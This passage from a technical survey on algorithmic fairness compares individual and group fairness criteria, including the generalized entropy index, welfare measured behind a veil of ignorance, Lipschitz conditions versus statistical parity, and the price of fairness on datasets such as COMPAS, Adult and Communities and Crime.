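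Speicher and colleagues ranked people by predicted probability and varied the share who received a negative prediction. For all three types of classifier, the index kept rising with that share, while accuracy rose and then fell. For example, about 25% of the people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. Predicting that everyone does would be right for 25% of them and give an index of 0.03, while predicting that nobody does would be right for 75% but give an index of 0.17. The variance in benefits is the same in both cases, but the index is lower for the favourable prediction because the average benefit is higher. Speicher and colleagues also prove that the model with the lowest index can be arbitrarily less accurate than the most accurate one.

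The between-group part was a small fraction of the total. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with groups based on gender and race, it never exceeded about 0.01, while the whole index reached almost 0.6. Its share grew when more attributes defined the groups. The share also varied between classifiers with similar accuracies and overall indices. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest had accuracies of 66%, 67% and 65% and overall indices of 0.145, 0.151 and 0.134, but the random forest had a much smaller between-group share for some groupings, such as gender.

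They also trained logistic models to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, tightening the constraint in steps from none to the strictest. As the between-group part fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. At some settings, the total index was higher than with no constraint. This supports the stronger claim that the proof leaves open, but only for one method on one dataset.

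Jin and colleagues examined the opposite question of whether limiting the whole index also helps groups. They trained classifiers that choose at random among cutoffs, with an upper limit on the index. As they tightened the limit, the between-group part rose on the Adult data (men and women) and fell on the COMPAS data (white and African-American defendants). The gaps in false positive and false negative rates also moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. They conclude that controlling the index has no specific effect on equalized odds. This is plausible because the between-group part was so small that a classifier could lower the total considerably while that part moved either way.

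They also prove that equalized odds makes the between-group part 0 if the same share of each group deserves a positive prediction. If the shares differ, the between-group part may not be 0. For example, if both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 20%, but 50% of one group and 80% of the other deserve a loan, the average benefit differs between the groups. In the first group, undeserved loans and wrongful rejections each affect 10% of people, so they balance. In the second, they affect 4% and 16%, which lowers the average benefit by 0.12.

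Researchers still define benefits in different ways. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) gives a benefit of 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrongful rejection counts the same as an undeserved acceptance. For a classifier with accuracy p, the index with an exponent of 2 is (1 − p)/(2p). The total therefore depends only on accuracy, and only the split into within-group and between-group parts adds information.

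### Welfare behind a veil of ignorance

A model can score better on an inequality index even though it leaves almost everyone worse off. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four models and five people. The table adds the index with an exponent of 2 and the paper's own measure with an exponent of 0.5.

| Model | Benefits | Index | Welfare |
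|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.047 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

The index rates model A as fairer than model D, although four of the five people do better under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. It also gives A and C the same score. The welfare measure ranks C first, then D, A and B.

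The measure is the average of each person's benefit raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

U = (1/n) × Σ bᵢ^α

With such a power, extra benefit counts for less the more a person already has. Heidari and colleagues justify it with the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Someone choosing between models imagines being one of the people affected, without knowing which one. A cautious person in this position would want a high average benefit but also a low risk of a bad result. The measure is this person's expected satisfaction, and a smaller α represents more caution. The argument depends on treating fairness as a choice under risk, which people who object to inequality in itself may not accept.

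When two models have the same average benefit, the welfare measure ranks them the same way as the generalized entropy index with the same exponent. When the averages differ, a model with more inequality can rank higher if its average benefit is also higher. No value of the measure represents perfect fairness, so it can only be used to compare models. Overestimates also raise the score. In the eight-person example with c = 1 and α = 0.5, model P scores 1.06, a perfect model 1 and model Q 0.85. Without a penalty for error, the model with the highest score would give everyone the highest possible prediction.

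Heidari and colleagues therefore minimise prediction error subject to a lower limit τ on welfare. For linear regression with c = 1, the problem is

minimise Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)² subject to (1/n) × Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ + 1)^α ≥ τ

Each benefit is linear in the weights, and raising it to a power between 0 and 1 gives a concave function, so the models that meet the limit form a convex set. Heidari and colleagues present this as the first practical way to bound inequality between individuals. For linear regression, however, an upper limit on the generalized entropy index with an exponent of 2 also gives a convex set, because it only requires the standard deviation of the benefits to be at most a fixed multiple of their average.

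They tested the constraint on regression with the data on crime in American communities, rescaling the outcomes from 0 to 1 and reversing them so that higher values were better. They measured inequality with the Atkinson index, which ranks models in the same order as generalized entropy for exponents between 0 and 1. As they raised τ, prediction error increased and inequality fell steadily.

The effect on similarity-based fairness was less consistent. Heidari and colleagues defined the distance between two communities as the difference between their outcomes, then averaged the amount by which differences in predictions exceeded this distance. The average fell at first, then rose back to its original level. The difference in average predictions between communities with and without a white majority changed in almost the same way.

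The reversal occurs because, as the limit becomes stricter, the model eventually meets it mainly by raising everyone's prediction. Heidari and colleagues prove that when a linear model fits the data perfectly, the best solution for any τ above 1 adds τ^(1/α) − 1 to every prediction. With α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, that is 0.21, about a fifth of the range of outcomes. This uniform increase lowers the inequality index when benefits vary, but it doesn't change the gap between any two people or any two groups.

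Measures based on the direction of errors responded differently. The gap in average underestimates between the two sets of communities fell to 0 because the model eventually stopped underestimating. The gap in average overestimates also fell, but never reached 0. On the COMPAS data, where the highest possible prediction is yes, the average violation of the similarity condition fell to 0 as almost every defendant received the favourable prediction.

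## When group and individual fairness conflict

Individual and group fairness can conflict when the groups' qualifications differ. If two groups have the same mix of qualifications, a model that treats similar people similarly also treats the groups alike. In the eight-person example, the individually fair model that predicts 3 for low profiles and 5 for high ones gives both groups predictions of 3, 3, 5 and 5, so it achieves exact statistical parity.

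### A limit on the gap between averages

Suppose a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L for all pairs of people, whatever their groups. Take two groups of equal size and pair each member of group 1 with a member of group 2. The gap between the groups' average predictions, m₁ and m₂, equals the average of the gaps within pairs, because each person belongs to exactly one pair. This average can't be larger than the average size of the gaps. The Lipschitz condition limits the size of each gap to L times the distance between the two people, so

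|m₁ − m₂| ≤ L × (average distance within pairs)

This is true of every possible pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' features, written W₁. It differs from the Wasserstein distance used earlier in averaging plain distances instead of squared ones. The result is

|m₁ − m₂| ≤ L × W₁

Groups of different sizes work the same way if people can be split into fractions and paired piece by piece.

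For example, the members of one group have 2, 5 and 8 years of experience, and those of another have 3, 6 and 10. Pairing them by rank gives distances of 1, 1 and 2 years, so W₁, the average distance, is 1.33 years. If L is $2,000 per year of experience, the groups' average predicted salaries can differ by at most $2,667. A model that adds $2,000 per year of experience reaches this limit.

The same pairing shows that the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' predictions is also at most L × W₁. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has no such limit, because it doesn't measure how far apart the predictions are.

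Dwork and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for decisions. If a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition with total variation distance, two groups' probabilities of getting a given decision differ by at most W₁, which they call the earthmover distance. Some classifier reaches this limit if no two people are more than 1 apart. The theorem needs this cap on distance because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Numerical predictions aren't bounded this way, so in regression some Lipschitz model always reaches the limit, by a standard result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality.

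Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, say the theorem also rules out achieving both kinds of fairness at once when the groups' features are very different. This overstates the theorem. A large W₁ means some individually fair model has a large gap between groups, but others may have none. Constant predictions never have a gap, and a model can also avoid one by ignoring the features on which the groups differ.

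### Groups that differ widely

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the two aims leave almost no room for a useful classifier. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and the similarity metric divides everyone into two clusters by credit score. People within a cluster are nearly identical, and the clusters are far apart. Scaled to 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Low credit scores | High credit scores |
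|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 |
| Majority | 90 | 810 |

A lender shows people with high scores a loan advertisement with better terms than the one it shows everyone else. This policy satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but only 10% of the minority see the better offer, compared with 90% of the majority.

To add statistical parity, let p be the chance of seeing the better offer in the low cluster and q the chance in the high one. Parity requires

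0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q

which is true only if p = q. Everyone must then have the same chance of the better offer, whatever their credit score.

Leaving parity out is also risky, because a lender who wanted no minority customers could replace the weaker offer with a message designed to drive people away. The lender would lose 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, and the Lipschitz condition would still hold.

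For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose what they call "fair affirmative action". It keeps statistical parity and applies the Lipschitz condition within each group, but not between groups:

1. Match each minority member to one or more majority members, so that the matches cover the majority evenly and the average distance is as small as possible. Similar minority members must have similar matches.
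2. Find the best individually fair classifier for the majority alone, using a loss that also counts the minority members matched to each person.
3. Treat each minority member like their matches.

The Lipschitz condition can still fail between groups, but the matching limits the size of the violations. For each minority member, the worst violation is the largest amount by which any comparison with a majority member exceeds the Lipschitz limit. The average of these worst violations is at most the average distance between matches. The matching also stops a firm from meeting its parity target by deliberately choosing the least qualified minority members, which simply dropping the condition between groups would allow.

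If people differ only on a single score, pairing them across groups by rank gives the smallest average distance within pairs. Someone at the 90th percentile of the minority is then treated like someone at the 90th percentile of the majority. The barycenter predictor also matches people by rank, but it moves both groups' predictions to a value in between.

### Two groups, two points apart

Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed raw predictions, N(4, 1) in group 1 and N(6, 1) in group 2. The most accurate way to reach statistical parity is to add 1 to every prediction in group 1 and subtract 1 from every prediction in group 2, which gives both groups the distribution N(5, 1). If one person from each group had a raw prediction of 5, the person in group 1 ends up with 6 and the person in group 2 with 4.

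A modeller could also make only a fraction t of the full adjustment, adding t to the predictions in group 1 and subtracting t in group 2. Xu and Strohmer use the fact that these partial adjustments make up the Pareto frontier. Among all adjustments that leave the same distance between the groups' distributions, the partial one changes the raw predictions least in average squared terms.

| t | Gap between group averages | Gap between equal raw predictions | Average squared change |
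|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The gap between group averages is 2(1 − t), and the gap between individuals with equal raw predictions is 2t. The two gaps always add up to 2, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

Full parity also reverses the order of about 42% of cross-group pairs, placing the member of group 2 below the member of group 1 despite a higher raw prediction. For example, someone in group 2 drops from 6.5 to 5.5, while someone in group 1 rises from 5.5 to 6.5.

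### Why the Lipschitz condition fails for every constant

Xu and Strohmer prove that the same thing happens in general. They start from a trained model's raw predictions and adjust them using only the prediction and the person's group. The distance between two people is the difference between their raw predictions, so before any adjustment the Lipschitz condition holds with K = 1. The theorem has two main assumptions:

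- The raw predictions have different distributions in different groups.
- The adjustment covers every possible raw prediction in every group, including values that nobody in the data has.

It also assumes that the distributions are continuous, with no ties. Under these assumptions, neither full parity nor any partial step towards it on the Pareto frontier satisfies the Lipschitz condition, however large the constant.

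If two groups start with different distributions of predictions and end with the same one, they can't both have had the same adjustment. The adjusted prediction must therefore depend on the group for at least one raw prediction. Two people with this raw prediction, one from each group, are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows a gap of K × 0 = 0 between their adjusted predictions, but these differ. A partial step multiplies the gap by t, which shrinks it but removes it only if t is zero.

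The result also holds for the whole model if the raw predictions depend only on qualifications. Two people with the same qualifications then get the same raw prediction, but the adjustment gives them different final predictions if they belong to different groups.

The second assumption matters when the groups don't overlap. Suppose raw predictions range evenly from 0 to 4 in group 1 and from 6 to 10 in group 2. Full parity adds 3 in group 1 and subtracts 3 in group 2. The closest members of different groups move from 4 and 6 to 7 and 3. The gap between them grows from 2 to 4, so the condition holds with K = 2 for all actual people. It fails only for hypothetical people, such as a member of group 1 with a raw prediction of 8. Xu and Strohmer defend the assumption by arguing that a model should be able to make a fair prediction for anyone. In most applications the groups will overlap anyway.

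### How much the (ε, δ) condition allows

The (ε, δ) condition tolerates a limited gap between people at distance zero, so it can survive an adjustment by group. Xu and Strohmer prove that full parity satisfies it if no prediction moves by more than (δ − ε)/2. Take two people whose raw predictions are less than ε apart. In the worst case, the adjustment moves them in opposite directions, so the new gap is less than

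(δ − ε)/2 + ε + (δ − ε)/2 = δ

If full parity would move someone further than this, a partial step may still be possible. Let M be the largest change that full parity makes to any prediction. A partial step changes predictions by at most t × M, so the condition is certain to hold if

t ≤ (δ − ε) / (2M)

In the two-group example, M is 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, t can be at most 0.5, which halves the gap between the group averages from 2 to 1. At t = 0.5, raw predictions of almost 5.25 in group 1 and 4.75 in group 2 become almost 5.75 and 4.25, a difference of nearly the full 1.5 that the condition allows. Full parity would require a δ of at least 2.5.

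Xu and Strohmer use groups like these, with equal spreads, to show that the limit of (δ − ε)/2 can't be relaxed without further assumptions about the distributions. For other distributions, the limit may be stricter than necessary.

A similar rule applies to a complete model. Suppose a salary model allows a gap of at most $1,000 between people half a year apart in experience, and a parity adjustment changes no salary by more than $3,000. The adjusted gap is at most $1,000 + 2 × $3,000 = $7,000. This guarantee is weak if the employer wanted people with similar experience to earn similar amounts.

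Because M is the largest change for anyone, groups with different spreads can be harder to deal with than groups with different averages. Suppose both groups average 5, but the standard deviation is 1 in group 1 and 3 in group 2. The squared-distance version of the Wasserstein distance is 2, the same as in the first example. Full parity gives both groups a standard deviation of 2 by doubling each person's distance from 5 in group 1 and cutting it by a third in group 2. Two people from different groups with raw predictions of 5 both stay at 5, but two with raw predictions of 6 end up 1.33 apart, and two with raw predictions of 8 end up 4 apart. The gap keeps growing with distance from 5, so if raw predictions have no upper or lower limit, even a tiny partial step breaks the (ε, δ) condition for someone.

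Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhou applied a method for removing group disparities to the yes/no outcomes in the Adult census data. Individual fairness fell more when the groups' features were further apart, and it was more likely to fall when the gap came from different averages rather than different spreads. This points the opposite way from the calculation above but doesn't contradict it, because the method and the type of outcome were different. It does suggest that a condition on the worst pair can be a poor guide to what happens to people overall.

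### Why random noise does not remove the conflict

Randomness can restore individual fairness in yes/no decisions. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) study applicants who change their features to get a better decision. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed threshold violates the Lipschitz condition no matter what constant is used, and that a random threshold can restore it if no narrow range of thresholds is too likely. For example, if a bank draws its threshold uniformly at random from credit scores between 600 and 700, each additional point raises an applicant's chance of approval by at most one percentage point.

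Random thresholds help because they smooth out a jump in outcomes between people with slightly different scores. In regression, the conflict with parity concerns people with the same score in different groups, so there is no such jump to smooth out.

Adding random noise that averages zero to the predictions of 6 and 4 in the two-group example leaves the expected predictions at 6 and 4. If both people get the same kind of noise, the distributions of their predictions have the same shape but different centres, so they also differ under any measure of distance between distributions. Xu and Strohmer prove both results for the parity adjustment in general. They also show that, when there are no ties, the most accurate adjustment involves no randomness, so noise only adds error. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would double the average squared change from 1 to 2.

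Enough randomness can satisfy both conditions, but only by ignoring qualifications. If everyone's prediction were drawn at random from N(5, 1), all individuals and both groups would have the same distribution of predictions. The average squared change would be 3, which is worse than the 2 from predicting 5 for everyone.

### Models that satisfy both conditions

Xu and Strohmer deliberately exclude constant predictions and lotteries. They call parity and individual fairness incompatible if adding the individual condition rules out the most accurate solution, even if other models satisfy both. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the result more strongly, as proof that the two kinds of fairness can't hold together under common conditions "except in trivial cases", but useful models can sometimes satisfy both.

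In the salary example from the section on convex formulations, group 1 averages one unit more schooling and one unit less experience than group 2. The most accurate weights, in thousands of dollars, are 3 for schooling and 1 for experience. Suppose that the features are normally distributed with the same spreads and correlations in both groups, and that knowing someone's group would not improve the prediction. The table compares three ways to reach exact statistical parity. Distance means how far apart two people are in schooling and experience.

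| Model | Lipschitz condition | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 3 and 1, then subtract 1 in group 1 and add 1 in group 2 | Fails for any K | 1 |
| Weights 2 and 2, same rule for everyone | Holds with K = 2.83 | 2 |
| Same prediction for everyone | Holds for any K | 10 |

The model with weights of 2 and 2 meets both conditions. Individual fairness doubles the error that parity adds, but the predictions aren't useless, because they still depend on schooling and experience.

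This solution depends on how the modeller measures distance. For example, one person might have average experience and one unit more schooling than average, while another has average schooling and three units more experience than average. The original model predicts that both will earn $3,000 more than average. The model with equal weights predicts $2,000 more for the first and $6,000 more for the second. If people count as similar when their original predictions are similar, as Xu and Strohmer assume, these two people are identical, but their predictions now differ by $4,000. They could belong to the same group, and then the group adjustment would have kept their predictions equal.

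Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, consider two groups and a model that may not use group membership. They prove that the most accurate predictor satisfying demographic parity generally doesn't preserve order within a group, so someone with a higher original prediction can end up with a lower final one than another member of the same group. This predictor uses both the best prediction of a person's outcome and an estimate of which group the person belongs to. When the model may use group membership, the order within each group never changes. Hiding the sensitive attribute therefore doesn't stop the most accurate predictor from treating groups differently, and it may create new inconsistencies within them. Divol and Gaucher add that predictions can depend on facts unrelated to the outcome because those facts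 reveal someone's group.

### Similarity by rank or by score

Parity and individual fairness can both be seen as treating similar people similarly. Xu and Strohmer distinguish between relative similarity, which compares people's positions within their own groups, and absolute similarity, which compares their positions among everyone.

In the two-group example, a raw prediction of 5 is at the 84th percentile of group 1 but the 16th percentile of group 2. By absolute similarity, two people with raw predictions of 5 are alike, but full parity gives the one in group 1 a 6 and the one in group 2 a 4. By relative similarity, the person in group 1 is like someone in group 2 with a raw prediction of 7, who is also at the 84th percentile. Full parity gives both of them a 6, while their raw predictions differ by 2. The raw predictions are therefore as inconsistent by relative similarity as full parity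 is by absolute similarity.

The choice depends on why the groups' scores differ. Xu and Strohmer give the example of a college that predicts applicants' grades from their test scores and wants the predictions to have the same distribution for men and women. If one gender scores lower because of worse schooling or a badly designed test, its top scorers may have as much potential as the other gender's. Dwork and colleagues describe this view as one philosophy behind affirmative action and suggest adjusting the distances between groups to reflect it. But if the test is equally accurate for both genders, comparing applicants by their rank within each gender would treat people with different expected grades as alike.

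### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness rest on the same moral assumptions and conflict only when people apply them carelessly. The argument runs as follows:

1. The rule that similar people deserve similar treatment is empty until someone decides which differences count. That decision depends on which advantages and disadvantages people are responsible for.
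2. The choice of a group measure depends on the same question. Statistical parity makes sense if differences between groups come from injustice, but not if they come from people's own choices.
3. Once an organisation has answered the question, it can find an individual measure and a group measure that both express its answer.
4. A conflict between the measures therefore means that they express different answers.

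For college admissions, Binns imagines that adversity costs applicants from group A an average of 100 points on the SAT. A metric can take this into account by treating a score of 1500 in group A like a score of 1600 in group B. Individual fairness under this metric then serves the same purpose as statistical parity. Binns pairs the measures like this:

| Cause of group differences | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
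|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome, whatever their group.

Binns also answers the objection that individual fairness is special because it treats people as individuals. A model still gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so it judges them by what happened to similar people in the past. Fully treating people as individuals would mean considering each case on its own, including facts that no feature records. On this view, individual fairness is closer to group fairness with very small groups. Eva, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, also doubts that individual and group fairness are far apart. He relates the Lipschitz condition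 to a group criterion called base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average predictions to correspond to differences in their actual outcomes. He argues that group criteria are at least as good as individual ones at detecting bias.

The theorem of Xu and Strohmer doesn't refute Binns, because its proof uses the raw metric, under which people with equal raw predictions are identical, and Binns accepts that this metric conflicts with statistical parity. Changing the metric removes the contradiction. Suppose an organisation decides that the whole 2-point gap in the two-group example is unjust, and adds 2 points to every prediction in group 1 before comparing people. Two people with raw predictions of 5, one from each group, are now 2 apart. Full parity also places them 2 apart, at 6 and 4, and it satisfies the Lipschitz condition under this metric with K = 1.

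A conflict is harder to avoid if the organisation thinks only half the gap is unjust. It would then add 1 point to raw predictions in group 1, treating a 4.5 in group 1 as equivalent to a 5.5 in group 2. A partial step of t = 0.5 gives both people a 5 and satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but the group averages still differ by 1. Full parity would give them 5.5 and 4.5. Binns presents the two causes as ends of a spectrum, so he could recommend a group measure that allows a gap of 1. But if a regulator requires full parity whatever the cause of the gap, the organisation can't satisfy both the regulator and its own metric in this way.

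Even people who agree that the whole gap is unjust can face a conflict, because injustice rarely affects all members of a group equally. Suppose everyone's true merit follows N(6, 1), but half of group 1, chosen at random, lost 4 points through discrimination. The groups' averages are again 4 and 6. Take three people with a true merit of 6:

| Person | Raw prediction | Percentile in own group | Prediction under full parity |
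|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, lost 4 points | 2 | 25th | 3.66 |
| Group 1, lost nothing | 6 | 75th | 6.34 |
| Group 2 | 6 | 50th | 5 |

The groups' distributions match exactly, but three equally deserving people get very different predictions. The member of group 1 who suffered no discrimination gains from the adjustment, while the one who did is still far behind. A metric that adjusted scores by adding 4 points only for people who had lost them would resolve the conflict, because the corrected scores satisfy both statistical parity and the Lipschitz condition. But the organisation would need to know who had lost points, which it can't tell from group membership alone.

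## What the trade-offs cost on real data

The theorems on group and individual fairness don't determine how much accuracy a model will lose on a particular dataset by satisfying either kind of fairness. Berk and colleagues proposed a measure of this loss, the price of fairness, and estimated it on six datasets. Later experiments have used different measures, so few of the results can be compared directly.

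### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the error of the best model under a fairness limit, divided by the error of the best unrestricted model, w*:

PoF(α) = (lowest error of any model w with f(w) ≤ α × f(w*)) / (error of w*)

Here f is one of the penalties f1, f2 and f3, and the error is the mean squared error. The number α is the share of the original unfairness that may remain. At α = 1 the limit has no effect and the price is 1. As α falls, the price rises or stays the same. A price of 1.2 means the limit increases the error by 20%.

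Suppose the unrestricted model in the salary example from the section on convex formulations has a mean squared error of 5. With equal weights on all pairs, its f1 is 22 and its f2 is 4.

| Share of unfairness allowed (α) | Price with f1 | Price with f2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.40 |

At α = 0.25, f2 can be at most 1, a quarter of its unconstrained value. Because f2 is the square of the mean gap, this halves the gap from $2,000 to $1,000. The error rises from 5 to 5.5, so the price of fairness is 5.5/5 = 1.10.

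Berk and colleagues measure unfairness relative to the unrestricted model because the penalties have very different scales on different datasets. But the resulting price of fairness doesn't show how unfair each model was originally. Suppose one employer's model has a mean gap of $4,000 and another's has a mean gap of $400. At α = 0.25, the gaps fall to $2,000 and $200. If the error rises by 5% for the first employer and 10% for the second, the second has the higher price of fairness, although its model was much fairer both before and after the restriction.

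The price of fairness also depends on how well the unrestricted model predicts. A constant prediction meets every fairness limit, and the error of the best constant is the variance of the outcomes. The price of fairness therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance that the unrestricted model explains. In the salary example, R² is two thirds and the maximum is 3. If R² were 10%, the maximum would be 1.11, however strict the limit. A low price of fairness may therefore only mean that the unrestricted model predicted poorly.

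### Six datasets

Berk and colleagues applied their penalties to these datasets:

| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Smaller group | Groups by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | 1,994 | 227 | Race |
| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | 5,969 | 385 | Gender |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 10,771 | Gender |
| COMPAS | Violent reoffending | 3,373 | 1,455 | Race |
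| Default | Missed credit card payment | 30,000 | 11,888 | Gender |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 27,478 | 12,079 | Gender |

Only the first two datasets have numerical outcomes. The other four have yes/no outcomes, for which Berk and colleagues used logistic regression and measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities. They tested the hybrid penalty, f3, only on these four.

The accuracy lost by making models fairer varied widely across datasets. With the individual penalty, error rose at a roughly constant rate as unfairness fell on four datasets, including both numerical ones. On COMPAS and Default, unfairness could fall up to a point with almost no increase in error, after which error rose sharply. The overall increase in error stayed small on COMPAS and Sentencing, but grew steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School.

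On four of the six datasets, individual fairness increased prediction error more than group fairness did at every level of unfairness between the two extremes. On the other two, COMPAS and Default, group fairness sometimes increased error more when the permitted unfairness was small.

The result on the four datasets is less informative than it sounds because f2 never exceeds f1. Any model that keeps f1 below 0.1 also keeps f2 below 0.1, so the individual limit is stricter than the group limit at the same value. It must therefore increase the error on the training data at least as much.

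The price of fairness avoids this problem by comparing equal proportional reductions. On the two numerical datasets, the price changed "in lock-step" for both penalties, and on Default it rose much more for group and hybrid fairness than for individual fairness. For regression, the study is therefore weak evidence that individual fairness has the higher price, although Berk and colleagues summarise the price as generally higher for individual fairness.

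Even the lock-step result may overstate how much group fairness reduces accuracy, because the extra penalty on large weights probably pushed the group-fair models towards constant predictions.

### Overfitting and separate models

Separate models for each group barely helped on new data, although they appeared to help a lot on the training data. Berk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: cross-validation usually chose a stronger penalty on large weights for separate models, which removed much of their benefit.

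Using a single model significantly raised the price of group fairness on Law School and substantially lowered the price of individual fairness on Adult. A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for these differences, because both datasets have more than 10,000 people in the smaller group.

The Communities and Crime result has another possible explanation. The single model doesn't use the group label, but the dataset includes figures on each community's racial makeup. Berk and colleagues removed only uninformative features, such as identification numbers. If the racial figures stayed in, the single model could already treat the groups differently, so training separate models would help less.

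### Limits of the design

The results for numerical outcomes depend on small samples. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test fold contains about 23 communities from the smaller group in the crime data, and about 38 people from the smaller group in the sentencing data. Berk and colleagues ran cross-validation once on each of these datasets. For the three largest datasets, they drew a random sample of 30% to 50% of the records and repeated the experiment three times.

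All the penalties share the same folds and the same small sample of cross pairs. This makes comparisons within a dataset more reliable, but an unusual sample would affect them all.

Berk and colleagues used only linear and logistic models, and they acknowledge that linear models predict poorly on some of the datasets. They wanted to study trade-offs, not to find the most accurate model. A more flexible model could lose more accuracy under a fairness limit, because it would have more to lose, or less, because it would have more ways to meet the limit.

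### What the datasets record

The groups in the crime data may not be what the paper describes. Berk and colleagues place a community in the smaller group if a variable called blackPerCap is higher than the corresponding variables for white, Indian, Asian and Hispanic residents. They describe these variables as percentages of the population, but "PerCap" is a common abbreviation of "per capita", which suggests that they measure income per head. If so, the smaller group consists of communities where Black residents have higher average incomes than the other groups, rather than communities where they are the most numerous. The calculations would still be correct, but they would measure a different kind of disparity.

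Each "individual" in this dataset is a community, so individual fairness means similar predictions for communities with similar crime rates. That matters if police departments use the predictions to assign officers, the use Berk and colleagues have in mind, but it is little evidence of how a model would treat similar people.

Other datasets leave out part of the process under study. Sentencing covers only people in prison, so it can't show whether judges spared one sex a prison term more often than the other. Its outcome is the sentence the judge gave, but a parole board can release someone well before that sentence ends. The outcome in COMPAS is an arrest for a violent crime, which depends on policing as well as on the defendant's behaviour. Law School includes only students who took the bar exam, so it omits anyone who dropped out earlier.

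### How far parity can go under an individual limit

Xu and Strohmer tested how far a model can move towards statistical parity without breaking an (ε, δ) condition. They predicted the grades of 20,454 law students, grouped as white or non-white, and the crime rates of the 1,994 American communities. In a third test, they predicted 11 numbers at once for each community, including house prices, rents and crime. For each task, they trained a linear model and a neural network, then adjusted the predictions towards parity.

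They set three individual limits for each model, which guaranteed compatibility with the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the path from the original predictions to full parity. In the units of the predictions, the tolerance δ − ε was 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73 for the linear model of grades, and 0.63, 1.25 and 1.88 for the linear model of crime.

The percentages follow from the tolerances Xu and Strohmer chose, not from the data. According to the theorem, a partial step t is safe if t ≤ (δ − ε)/(2M), where M is the largest change that full parity makes to any prediction. Xu and Strohmer set the tolerances to 30%, 60% and 90% of 2M, so the formula gives those percentages on any dataset.

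The table gives the paper's estimate of M and the root-mean-square change that full parity requires. M is larger than this typical change, and the difference between them is a more useful result.

| Task and model | Largest change (M) | Typical change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, linear | 0.959 | 0.074 | 13 |
| Grades, neural network | 1.265 | 0.084 | 15 |
| Crime, linear | 1.045 | 0.146 | 7 |
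| Crime, neural network | 1.385 | 0.150 | 9 |
| 11 community outcomes, linear | 3.396 | 0.278 | 12 |
| 11 community outcomes, neural network | 5.765 | 0.281 | 21 |

The ratios are large partly because of how Xu and Strohmer estimated M. They approximated the parity adjustment by shifting and stretching each group's predictions, then added the largest shift to the largest possible effect of the stretching. That effect grows with the most extreme prediction in the sample, so one student with an extreme prediction can raise M for everyone and make the guarantee more conservative. For grades, even the strictest tolerance is almost eight times the typical change, yet the guarantee covers only 30% of the path. Most pairs of students would probably stay within the limit much further along, but the experiment applies the guarantee and doesn't count actual violations.

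The guarantee for a complete model can also weaken quickly. The original linear model of grades satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 0.1265, so predictions for two students at distance 1 differ by at most 0.13. After 30% of the adjustment, the theorem guarantees only that they differ by at most 0.70. For the crime model, the limit at distance 1 rises from 1.03 to 1.66.

Although both studies use the crime data, these results can't be compared with the "price of fairness" values that Berk and colleagues report. Xu and Strohmer group communities by whether more than 30% of residents are African American, use 97 features instead of 128, and measure the distance between whole distributions of predictions.

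### Salaries and insurance charges

Zhao and Ng studied the trade-offs of individual fairness alone. Their regression datasets contain 10,000 salaries and the medical insurance charges of 1,338 people. They tested their neighbourhood penalty, which compares each person's prediction with the average for nearby people, against a pairwise penalty on the squared gap between the predictions for each pair of neighbours.

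They trained neural networks to predict the logarithm of each outcome, so a gap of 0.08 between two salaries means one is about 8% higher than the other. The table shows results for the salary test data. The errors are root mean squared errors in the original units, and the gap is the average difference between neighbours on the logarithmic scale. The normalised pairwise penalty adjusts for how many close neighbours each person has.

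| Penalty | Weight λ | Error | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,252 | 0.083 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.3 | 5,097 | 0.074 |
| Neighbourhood | 1 | 5,586 | 0.063 |
| Pairwise | 0.1 | 10,749 | 0.033 |
| Normalised pairwise | 0.1 | 5,546 | 0.078 |
| Normalised pairwise | 0.3 | 9,310 | 0.081 |

A mild neighbourhood penalty reduced both the error and the average gap. The price of fairness can't fall below 1 by definition, because it compares the best possible models, but a fairness penalty can improve accuracy on new data by reducing overfitting. The error fell by only 3% on a single split of the data, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

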